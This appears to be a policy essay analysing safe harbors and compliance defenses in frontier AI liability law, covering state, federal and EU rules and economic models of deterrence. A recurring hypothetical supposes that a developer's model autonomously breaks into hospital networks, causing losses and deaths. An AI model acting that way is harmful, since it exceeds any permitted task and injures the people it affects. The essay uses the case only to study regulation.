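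| EU AI Act, codes of practice | Following an approved code | A way to demonstrate compliance, and a possible reason for a lower fine | The company shows that it follows the code; the European Commission proves an infringement | Departing from the code |
| EU AI Act, harmonized standards | Following the standard | Rebuttable presumption of conformity | The company proves that it follows the standard; the Commission rebuts | Contrary evidence, or a duty outside the standard |

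New York came close to penalizing developers for creating risk. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite dropped the prohibition. A developer in New York can therefore owe up to $1 million for a first violation of the disclosure and reporting rules, and up to $3 million for later ones, but it owes nothing merely because its model was dangerous.

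Illinois was the first state to add yearly outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A clean audit would help a developer prove that it followed its protocol, while an audit that found a lapse would give the state much of the evidence for its case.

The defense in the Texas law requires a company to discover the violation, which it can do through user feedback, testing (including attacks by its own staff), or an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. Lawyers often describe the law as a safe harbor for companies that follow the NIST framework, but a company that follows it and finds nothing gets no defense from this clause. Most of the law's prohibitions require intent, such as an intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company seldom learns from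 testing what it meant to do, so the clause would mainly help one whose employees had broken the law without telling their superiors.

The clause also doesn't expressly require the company to correct what it found. That requirement is in a separate section, which makes the attorney general give 60 days' notice before suing. To avoid the suit, a company must fix the violation, document the fix, and change its policies to prevent a repeat. If it does not, the penalty ranges from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have cured, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

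Colorado had a more demanding version of the same idea. Under its 2024 act, a company had to prove that it had found the violation, cured it, and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. But Colorado postponed the act to June 2026 and replaced it before then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14 and describes it as based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The old presumption let a company establish reasonable care by carrying out a list of such duties, and a law that mostly requires notices has far fewer duties on which to base a presumption.

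The European Union's AI Act treats codes of practice and harmonized standards differently. A company that makes general-purpose models may rely on an approved code of practice to show that it has met its duties. A company that follows a harmonized standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to have met the duties that the standard covers, but no others. If the standard had no test for unprompted break-ins, Larkfield would have to defend that part of its safety work without the presumption. A company may follow neither the code nor the standard, but then it must show that it met its duties in some other adequate way.

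The Commission can fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, it must consider any commitments the company made under a code. The act doesn't fix the size of the reduction, but even a small one could be valuable. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million, so a 10 percent cut would save up to €60 million. A 10 percent cut from SB 53's maximum would save $100,000.

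### Following one's own protocol in California

Most of SB 53's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must "write, implement, comply with," and publish a protocol for catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes certain misleading statements, or breaks its own protocol.

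Releasing a dangerous model is not on that list, so a developer that follows an adequate protocol has done everything required of it and doesn't need a defense. The Texas law lets a company cite the same good conduct when it asks a court to excuse a violation, but under SB 53 the state has to prove that the developer departed from its protocol.

A developer that tries in good faith to follow its protocol but misses a step has still failed to comply. Its good faith could at most affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

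Larkfield followed its protocol, so the attorney general would have to challenge the protocol itself. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state could argue that a protocol with no test for such attacks does not comply with the law. Larkfield would answer that the law only requires it to describe its approach to ten topics, including how it sets and assesses danger thresholds, and lets the company choose the thresholds. Even if the state won, the maximum fine of $1 million would be a quarter of what the missing program would have cost.

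The memo would matter more if Larkfield had made public statements about its safety work. SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its protocol. The rule exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless statement isn't exempt.

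Suppose Larkfield's release report states that the company found no serious risk of autonomous hacking. If the executive who approved the report had read the memo, Larkfield could hardly claim good faith. If she had never heard of the memo, she was honest, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to publish the statement without consulting the engineers who worked on hacking. If the danger first came to light after publication, the good-faith exception would probably protect the company. SB 53 thus has its own version of a known-danger exception, but it applies to a developer's public statements, not its releases.

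A law that enforces a developer's promises gives the developer a reason to promise less. "We will delay release if a model passes this threshold" creates a duty that the state can enforce, while "we will consider delaying release" creates almost none. A developer can also change its protocol, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, that rule would let Larkfield drop an inconvenient test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the change three weeks later without being fined. Reporters and rivals would notice, which is a real deterrent for a company that sells to cautious customers.

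Complying with SB 53 wouldn't protect Larkfield against the hospital's lawsuit, because the law adds to existing duties and does not limit existing remedies. The hospital could still argue negligence, and Larkfield could offer its compliance as evidence of care, as it could at common law.

SB 53 has only one deemed-compliance rule, which covers incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead, but it violates SB 53 if it doesn't comply with that rule.

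### The companies' proposals of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation, asking Congress to adopt the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks. According to the blueprint, liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Less than two weeks earlier, the Illinois Senate had sent SB 3444, the shield that OpenAI supported, back to committee.

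The two positions do not quite contradict each other. SB 3444's safe harbor had conditions and did not protect reckless developers, so a supporter could deny that it was a blanket one. OpenAI's sentence also would not rule out a conditional safe harbor like Ball's. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's annotated copy of the blueprint, Khan (2026) calls the sentence a stance rather than a standard. She argues that, to be usable, it would have to specify the standard of care, who may sue, and whether compliance with the framework is a safe harbor or only evidence of due care. She also objects that the blueprint ties accountability to the severity of the harm, whereas liability usually depends on conduct, so victims of serious but smaller harms might have no recourse.

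OpenAI's blueprint does contain one compliance defense, in its section on testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main body for evaluating AI models, would have to test the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model "without penalty". A developer that submitted its model and waited could not be fined for skipping the evaluation. Khan points out that this rule would weaken the requirement most when the center was busiest. She suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead.

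Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later. Khan describes it as modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. Such a system could support a stronger compliance defense. Geistfeld's argument for deferring to regulators applies where they have settled the whole safety question, and an agency that can refuse permission comes closer to doing that than one that only gives advice. If a regulator had tested Larkfield's model for break-ins and cleared it, Larkfield could reasonably ask a court to give that decision great weight. Under OpenAI's plan, Larkfield would have only a set of findings and its own response to them, which might help either side.

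In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company that keeps this promise gets no legal protection in return. But if most of the industry starts to use outside auditors, a victim could cite that custom against a developer that had no outside auditor.

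### How the Frontier Act treats compliance

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, would give developers no compliance defense against penalties or lawsuits. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish a safety protocol and follow it. A court could fine them up to $1 million for each day of each violation. As in California, a developer that followed its protocol would meet the duty to follow it, but the protocol would have to satisfy minimum requirements written by a new under secretary of commerce, which could close some of the gaps in a company's own plan.

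"Very large" developers, which the bill defines as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". That means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

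This resembles Judge Hand's formula, but Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, while the bill compares all the model's benefits with all its remaining catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkfield's first model would bring $500 million in benefits and carry $10 million in expected harm from break-ins. Its benefits are 50 times the expected harm, so it passes without the $4 million program, even though omitting the program would make Larkfield negligent under Hand's test. The developer of a more useful model could leave out more low-cost precautions and still pass.

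The two tests agree more closely on whether to release a model at all. If the benefits were worth $50 million and the remaining risk $100 million, Hand's comparison would also favor waiting, because the cost of waiting would be the lost benefits. A legislator who wanted to keep the bill's comparison could also require the developer to have taken every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The bill also leaves open who estimates the benefits and whether they include the developer's own profits.

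A developer would not owe a fine for failing the test. The penalties in that part of the bill are for not hiring a verifier, denying it access, failing to file or publish reports, or misrepresenting things in them. If the verifier recommended the $4 million program, Larkfield would have 14 days to describe what it intended to do. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough, and Larkfield would have to publish a summary of the assessment. Larkfield could accept a negative opinion and owe no penalty, as long as it filed everything on time.

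The government could intervene only if the commerce secretary used the emergency power to suspend or restrict a model. Before issuing a first, provisional order, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. This would suit Larkfield well, because it could install the program and keep its model on the market. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would be $10 million per violation per day.

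The Frontier Act's exception for honest statements resembles California's but adds less protection, because the federal prohibition is narrower. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements whether or not the developer knew they were misleading, so its exception matters to a company that made an honest mistake. The Frontier Act prohibits only inaccurate statements or false impressions that a developer conveys "knowingly", and only in the report it publishes with a model. It exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith, but few statements could be both knowingly inaccurate and made in good faith, so the exception would rarely decide a case. Larkfield's executive who had never heard of the memo would be safe under the federal rule even if she had been careless.

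Employees who disclosed such a memo would also have less protection, because the July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower provisions, although members of the public could submit incident reports in confidence.

The bill would leave most lawsuits to state law. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve laws that apply to everyone, which would include ordinary negligence law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalized.

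The bill has not advanced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a different version that would leave stronger state laws standing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reports. Larkfield could then no longer accept a bad opinion and continue as before. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce the bill again.

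### Immunity for verifiers

Ball would protect a developer that passes an audit, whereas the Frontier Act would protect the auditor. Under the Act, if a catastrophic risk from a model materialized, nobody could sue a verifier that had assessed the model while licensed, except through one narrow federal claim.

That claim would cover only death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other medical products in public health emergencies. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that acted consistently with its legal obligations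 could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

Suppose Larkfield hires a verifier whose lead assessor signs off on the model without running the hacking tests, because he wants to keep the client. The model later breaks into hospital networks, causing $2 billion in damage and three deaths. The hospitals could not recover their losses from the verifier even if they proved willful misconduct. The families of the dead could sue, but the verifier would argue that keeping a client is not a "wrongful purpose". The families also couldn't demand internal documents until a judge rejected a motion to dismiss, so they would have to allege what the assessor intended without seeing his messages.

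There is a reasonable argument for protecting verifiers. A verifier's fee is tiny next to the losses a frontier model could cause, and even a careful verifier can miss things. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If every missed flaw could bring a billion-dollar lawsuit, few organizations might apply for a license, and insurers might refuse to cover those that did. If verifiers were protected, victims could still sue the developer, which has far more money.

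Immunity also removes less deterrence than it seems to. Suppose a verifier with $30 million in assets could spend another $1 million to catch a flaw that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The extra work is worth $10 million to the public. But a verifier, like a developer, can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss from skipping the work is only $30,000 even without immunity, and it would skip the work either way. Compulsory insurance would change this more than lawsuits alone. With $2 billion of cover, the expected payout would be $2 million, and an insurer able to tell careful verifiers from careless ones could charge the careless ones about that much more, which exceeds the cost of the extra work.

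The bill relies on licensing instead. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if the models it verified failed to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure was the developer's. Otherwise it would lose its license even if it had been careful. Fathom (2026), the group behind California's SB 813, praised the bill for holding both AI companies and verifiers accountable. Verifiers could lose their licenses, but they would owe almost nothing to victims, and the bill sets no fine even for a verifier that knowingly misrepresents its findings. Punishing that would depend on general laws against lying to the government.

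The threat of losing a license works only if the government checks often enough. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Suppose a careless pass cost the verifier a license worth $30 million in future income. If the government repeated one assessment in ten, skipping the extra work would cost the verifier $3 million on average, so it would spend the $1 million to do the work. If the government repeated only one in a hundred, the expected cost would be $300,000, and the verifier would skip the work. The government might also hesitate to revoke a license when few other verifiers could take over the clients.

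Some protection for verifiers seems justified, but this version is too broad. Congress could allow claims for gross negligence and cap what a verifier pays at a multiple of its fees, which would keep the business insurable. It could also drop the rule that bars all claims for property damage. A cyberattack may cause enormous losses without directly injuring anyone, and under that rule its victims could not sue even a corrupt verifier.

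### Credit for reporting one's own violations

The Frontier Act would also require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its protocol. The auditor would have to describe any material departures, and a redacted copy of the report would go to the U.S. attorney general. If Larkfield had promised a monthly security test and skipped it for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million. The court could set a lower amount, but the bill doesn't reduce the penalty for developers that discover their own lapses, so they would have a reason to choose less thorough auditors.

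A penalty reduction for self-reported violations would counter this. The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered one since the 1990s. An AI version might cut a fine by three-quarters if the developer found the violation through an audit or routine testing, reported it within a few weeks, and corrected it by a deadline. Unlike a discount for following the protocol, this would reward the company for looking for violations. The public would also benefit, since the state would learn of violations it might otherwise have missed.

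Several laws and bills contain parts of this idea. Colorado's since-replaced act excused companies that found and cured violations, and the Texas law excuses those that find them. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities setting a fine consider whether the company itself reported the infringement. Early drafts of SB 1047 excused a developer's honest mistake about an exemption if the developer reported it in time. The Frontier Act lets verifiers keep their licenses if they reported the problem, but it gives developers no similar credit.

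A reduction like this needs exclusions for bad faith. A company should not get the reduction if it disclosed the violation after learning that the state was already investigating, reported only part of what it found, or had committed the same violation before. The most important exclusion is for violations the company knew about before the audit. Without it, a company could ignore a danger for as long as that was profitable, then hire an auditor to find it and claim the reduction.

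The Larkfield example shows a problem with that last exclusion. Suppose Larkfield's engineer writes the memo in early January, an auditor reports the same danger 60 days later, and the company tells the state at once and installs the program within 30 days. Larkfield knew of the danger before the audit, so a strict exclusion would deny it any credit. Managers who expect this might keep the audit secret.

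A legislature could instead limit the exclusion to the period of neglect. Say the fine is $100,000 for each day that the developer leaves a serious danger unaddressed. Larkfield would pay the full rate for the 60 days of neglect, which is $6 million, and a quarter of that rate for the 30 days of repairs, which is $750,000. If it hid the danger and the state found out after a year, it would owe $36.5 million. Larkfield would expect to save money by hiding the danger only if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 18 percent, so the rule would work much better alongside compulsory audits and protection for engineers who speak up.

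## Whether legal certainty makes developers more careful

Supporters of compliance defenses say that legal certainty helps the public as well as developers. They argue that a company will comply if it knows what the law requires, but may take risks or give up on a useful product if it has to guess. Economists have modeled this question since the 1980s, mostly with railroads and polluters in mind. In their models, a clear rule makes a company more careful if it was doing less than the rule requires, and can make it less careful if it was doing more.

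### Two effects of a vague standard

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled a company that must choose how much risk to create before it knows what a court will accept. They published the analysis in its final form in 1986. One of their examples is a railroad whose engines throw sparks into neighboring fields. More risk (x) brings the railroad more benefit, B(x), because it can run more trains or spend less on spark arresters, though each step adds less than the last. The risk also imposes a loss on the neighbors, L(x), which grows faster and faster. The railroad cares only about its expected gain, and it knows only F(x), the chance that a court will find a given level of risk too high. If the court does, the railroad pays the whole loss. Its expected gain is therefore:

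B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Let x* be the level of risk that is best for society. If the railroad knew that the court would draw the line exactly there, it would choose x*, because one step further would make it liable for everything. When the line is uncertain, the railroad's gain from going slightly beyond x* is:

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

L′ and F′ are the rates at which the loss and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first part of the expression is the added loss that the railroad expects its neighbors to bear because it may escape liability, which gives the railroad an incentive to be too careless. The second part is the added chance of having to pay the whole loss, including the loss that would have happened at x* anyway. The railroad may be too careful in order to avoid that payment.

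Legal uncertainty can affect how careful companies are even if courts are right on average. Calfee and Craswell found that when courts' errors are spread evenly around the correct limit, a railroad will usually be too careful, except when that limit is very close to zero. A sensible limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe is also close to zero, so developers may fall under this exception if their uncertainty about what courts will accept is large compared with that limit.

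The result also depends on the penalty for a slight violation. If a court charged only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, a company just over the legal limit would pay almost nothing, and uncertainty could only make companies less careful. With a fixed penalty, a company just over the limit pays as much as a reckless one. Calfee and Craswell calculated that the right fixed penalty is L′(x*) ÷ F′(x*), the extra harm from a little more risk divided by the resulting increase in the chance of a penalty. A fixed penalty therefore works only if being more careful noticeably lowers a developer's chance of paying it.

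### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield is planning another model and can choose among three levels of care. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The penalty for creating an unreasonable risk is 80.

| | Low care | Standard care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Expected harm to the public | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Total cost to society | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| Chance of a penalty, strong enforcement | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
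| Larkfield's expected cost | 72 | 52 | 49 |
| Chance of a penalty, weak enforcement | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Larkfield's expected cost | 24 | 28 | 46.6 |

High care is best for society. Under strong enforcement, moving from standard to high care costs Larkfield 25 and saves it 28 in expected penalties, so it takes high care. Under weak enforcement, the same move would save it only 6.4, and even standard care costs more than it saves, so Larkfield takes low care.

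Now the legislature adds a safe harbor for any developer that takes at least standard care. Standard care costs Larkfield 20 and high care costs 45, and neither carries any risk of a penalty, so Larkfield takes standard care however strong enforcement is. If enforcement was strong, as in a state with a capable attorney general, the safe harbor raises expected harm from 10 to 40. If enforcement was weak, it lowers expected harm from 100 to 40.

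Now suppose the conditions are loose enough for Larkfield to meet them on paper by spending 5, which leaves expected harm at 95. Larkfield does this under both strong and weak enforcement, because every alternative costs it more. Under strong enforcement, the total cost to society rises from 55 to 100. Under weak enforcement, Larkfield spends 5 to reduce harm by 5, so society is no better off, and the attorney general can no longer sue.

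The next table compares these rules with others a legislature might choose. Each entry gives the care Larkfield would take and the total cost to society.

| Rule | Strong enforcement | Weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 80, no defense | High, 55 | Low, 100 |
| Safe harbor for standard care | Standard, 60 | Standard, 60 |
| The same harbor, open to paper compliance | Paper, 100 | Paper, 100 |
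| Safe harbor for high care only | High, 55 | Low, 100 |
| Penalty cut by a quarter for standard care or better | Standard, 60 | Low, 100 |
| Standard care compulsory, no defense | High, 55 | Standard, 60 |
| Penalty of 320, no defense | High, 55 | High, 55 |

The 25 percent discount does worst among the rules that don't reward paper compliance. With these figures, any discount above about 11 percent removes the incentive for high care under strong enforcement, but a discount must exceed 50 percent to create an incentive for standard care under weak enforcement. A legislature that compromises between a full harbor and no defense can therefore end up with a worse result than either.

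A safe harbor is also worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes. Suppose a state capped the penalty for a dangerous release at $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. Even if a developer had a 90 percent chance of paying the penalty, it would not spend $20 million to avoid it. SB 1047's maximum of $10 million for a first violation involving a $100 million model wouldn't justify that spending either. With penalties that low, a harbor could attract only developers that were already careful or that could cheaply meet its conditions on paper. A harbor against damages after a catastrophe could be worth far more, which may be why the industry's proposals concentrate on damages.

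The figures favor high care by a small margin. If high care left expected harm at 20 instead of 10, its total cost would be 65, and standard care would be best. Larkfield would still take high care under strong enforcement, because the penalty and its chances of paying it would be the same. Strong enforcement would then make Larkfield too cautious, and the safe harbor would correct this. Supporters of compliance defenses often assume that developers are in this position, and opponents assume the reverse, but neither side has measured it.

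### A minimum standard with liability behind it

The compulsory rule does better than the safe harbor in the table, and two older models explain why. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983, with another version published in 1984) compares regulation with liability for harm. It assumes that companies know how much harm they could do, while the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for all of them. In the model, liability makes the most dangerous companies take the most care, but not enough, because some victims never sue and some companies can't pay in full.

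In Shavell's numerical example, a company would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, with every thousand-dollar amount equally likely. If victims could not sue, the best regulatory standard would require each company to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer companies and too little for the more dangerous ones. If victims can sue, nine in ten do, and companies have $80,000 in assets, the best standard falls to $70. That standard affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the others already spend more than $70 for fear of being sued.

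If complying with the standard gave immunity from suits, every company would spend only $70. The regulator could raise the standard back to $86.12, but the most dangerous companies would no longer take the extra care that liability had led them to take. Shavell noted that compliance does not usually give immunity under the law, and that regulatory requirements tend to be minimal, as is best in the model.

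The model also has a case in which immunity would not make companies less careful. If companies have only $60,000 in assets and half the victims sue, the threat of liability is too weak to make any of them go beyond the standard, so regulation alone is best.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987, published in the American Economic Review in 1990). In their model, a company can pay for any harm it causes and is always sued after an accident, but it doesn't know what precautions the court will require. They showed that the company takes too little precaution if its uncertainty is wide, if the last steps of precaution are expensive, or if it expects lenient courts, and too much if its uncertainty is narrow. Their example of wide uncertainty was genetic engineering, which was new at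 the time. Frontier AI would be a similar case today.

In the model, adding a safety regulation that the government enforces with certainty always makes the company take more precaution, because the company then knows that no court will accept less. This is an improvement only if the company was taking too little. The regulation should require less than the best level of precaution, because the remaining threat of liability will push the company the rest of the way. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

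The regulation that Kolstad and colleagues describe sets a minimum level of care, since a court can always require more. A safe harbor attached to the same standard would also make it the maximum the law requires. Legislators who set a modest standard because they expected lawsuits to lead developers to take more care would therefore make a mistake if they later gave a defense to everyone who met it.

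The Larkfield example assumes that the state can enforce the compulsory rule even though it is too weak to enforce the penalty. This is plausible because checking whether a developer ran a list of tests is easier than proving that it created an unreasonable risk. But enforcing a rule before any harm occurs has a cost that negligence law avoids. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) points out that regulators have to check conduct whether or not it causes harm, while courts judge negligence only after an accident. This cost matters less for frontier AI than for driving or construction, because a handful of developers release a handful of models each year.

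### What developers gain from certainty

Companies have good reasons to want clear law even if clarity does nothing for safety. According to Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, greater uncertainty may lead a company to comply slightly more or slightly less, and it gains little from the adjustment. But the regulator also becomes more likely to disapprove of its conduct, and that loss is large. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they add that uncertainty harms companies when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. They are therefore not surprised that big corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favorable ones to get them.

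In the example, high care under strong enforcement costs Larkfield 49, including 4 for the risk of a penalty it did little to deserve. A clear duty to take high care would cost it 45. A legislature could use this difference to bargain for more safety, by offering certainty only to developers that meet a demanding standard of care. The safe harbor for high care in the table does this, and it keeps Larkfield careful while saving it 4. Developers who say they want certainty, and not leniency, should be willing to take that offer.

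*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, treats companies as choosing legal positions according to how likely each is to survive a challenge. It finds that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions and larger private gains, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A safe harbor would be vulnerable to the same decline, since lawyers would have fixed conditions to work on.

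The best economic argument for a full defense is that the threat of lawsuits can keep companies from releasing useful products. In the model in Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, courts make mistakes, so this threat discourages careful companies along with careless ones. The public also gains more from innovation than the innovators do. If a regulator can learn something in advance about how risky each company is, it can set safety standards on that basis. Compliance should then sometimes bar lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

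Suppose Larkfield expects its model to earn 47 before the cost of care and penalties, and the public would gain another 30 that Larkfield can't charge for. Under strong enforcement with no defense, the cheapest way to release the model would cost Larkfield 49, so it drops the project. Society misses out on a net gain of 22, which is the total benefit of 77 minus the 55 that high care and the remaining harm would cost. With a safe harbor for standard care, Larkfield releases the model and society gains 17. With a safe harbor for high care, it releases the model at a cost of 45 and society gains the full 22.

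The case for a defense is therefore strong when good models are barely profitable, but it supports a demanding defense over an easy one. It also gets weaker as profits grow. OpenAI and Anthropic earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so an expected penalty of a few million is unlikely to keep their main models off the market. The same penalty might discourage a smaller company, or a release that brings in little money, such as open weights for researchers.

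Making the law clear also takes legislators more work. In a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compared rules with standards. In his terms, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterward. A rule takes more work to write, but it is easier for people to predict what it means and for courts to apply it. Rules are therefore worth writing when the same conduct happens often, as with speeding.

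Frontier models are few and differ from one another, which favors a standard such as reasonable care over a rule. But each developer spends heavily on predicting the law, and a wrong guess could be catastrophic, so the case for a standard is weaker than the small number of releases suggests. Kaplow also stressed that a rule can be complex. A safe harbor can set different tests for different capabilities, though each added test makes it more expensive to write and update.

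### Why a company may prefer not to look

The analysis so far assumes that a company knows how careful it has been. In practice, a company learns about many of its failures by looking for them, and liability can discourage it from looking. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) studies companies that are liable for wrongs their employees commit. Employees' interests differ from the company's, and controlling employees costs money. The paper assumes that the purpose of the law is to minimize the combined cost of wrongdoing and of preventing it.

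Strict liability gives a company good reason to prevent wrongdoing through better pay or financial controls. Unlike a rule that excuses reasonable companies, it also makes the company weigh the full social cost when deciding how much business to do. But it can discourage monitoring, investigating and reporting, because these measures prevent some misconduct but also help the government detect wrongdoing and give it evidence against the company.

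Suppose Larkfield could audit a model it has already released. The audit would cost $1 million and have a 20 percent chance of finding a past violation. The state would have a 10 percent chance of discovering such a violation without an audit, and a 50 percent chance once an audit report existed. If the penalty is $80 million, Larkfield's expected penalty is $1.6 million without the audit and $8 million with it. Including its price, the audit would raise Larkfield's expected costs by $7.4 million, even if it would let the company stop a danger to the public.

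A full safe harbor for self-reported violations would lead Larkfield to audit, because it would pay $1 million for the audit and owe nothing for any violations it reported. But Larkfield would also have less reason to avoid violations, since it could report them without being fined. A better arrangement has a moderate fine for reported violations and a much larger one for unreported violations. If Larkfield owed $8 million for a reported violation and $140 million for an unreported one, auditing would cost it $2.6 million on average and not auditing would cost $2.8 million, so it would audit. It would also report any violation it found, because hiding one would cost $70 million on average.

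This has the structure of what Arlen and Kraakman call a composite regime, in which penalties are high but reduced for companies that monitor and report. Under their proposal, even a company that did everything right would pay a substantial fine, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, to cover violations that go unnoticed. They thought that neither the US sentencing guidelines for companies nor the state laws that keep environmental audits confidential gave companies enough reason to monitor, investigate and report. Their main subject is intentional wrongdoing, but they expect the basic structure to work for accidents when the underlying liability is strict.

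*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors that could give AI companies either a reduced penalty or immunity. By Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning, the reduced penalty is better.

### Reasonable care and reasonable assurance

When California legislators replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care in SB 1047, they lowered what the law required of developers and may also have changed how predictable it was. In Calfee and Craswell's model, changing a standard generally moves behavior in the same direction, but by a smaller amount. Calfee and Craswell also found that tightening a standard can occasionally make companies less careful, if it leaves them little chance of avoiding liability by improving.

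Reasonable assurance could have that effect, because even a faultless developer may fail to meet it. Suppose that under strong enforcement it raised the chance of a penalty from 0.9 to 0.95 for low care, from 0.4 to 0.8 for standard care and from 0.05 to 0.35 for high care. Larkfield's expected costs would then be 76, 84 and 73. It would still take high care, so the stricter wording would not improve safety, and Larkfield would pay 24 more than under reasonable care. If the chance of a penalty for high care were 0.5, high care would cost 85 and Larkfield would take low care, unless it decided not to release the model. Supporters of reasonable assurance would count a decision not to release as a success when the model is dangerous.

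The stricter test, reasonable assurance, looks better if enforcement is weak. The state can show a lack of reasonable assurance by asking for the developer's grounds and pointing out that there are none, whereas to show a lack of reasonable care it has to prove what a careful developer would have done. If this raised the chances of a penalty under weak enforcement to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for low, middle and high care, Larkfield's costs would be 64, 68 and 53, and it would move from low care to high care.

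A court or agency might not apply the stricter test as written. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which draws on British regulators, argues that rules requiring an outcome become much less strict once the regulator issues guidance on how to meet them. Regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, since no system can prevent every failure. The resulting standard of "due diligence" requires more than reasonable care but much less than an absolute duty. If reasonable assurance had been relaxed in the same way, the drafts of SB 1047 would have differed less in practice.

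A compliance defense does more good under reasonable assurance than under reasonable care, if it requires high care. In the first of these examples, a defense for developers that had used every recognized test and outside check could reduce a high-care developer's chance of a penalty from 0.35 back to 0.05. High care would then cost Larkfield 49 and standard care 84, so Larkfield would save 35 by taking high care. Under reasonable care, developers already have a strong incentive to take high care, and the defense adds only a little certainty.

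### Bankruptcy, racing and new dangers

The Larkfield example assumes that the company can pay the penalty, that nothing is lost by spending time on safety, and that everyone knows how much harm remains at each level of care. Each assumption is doubtful for AI, and recent theoretical models deal with some of them.

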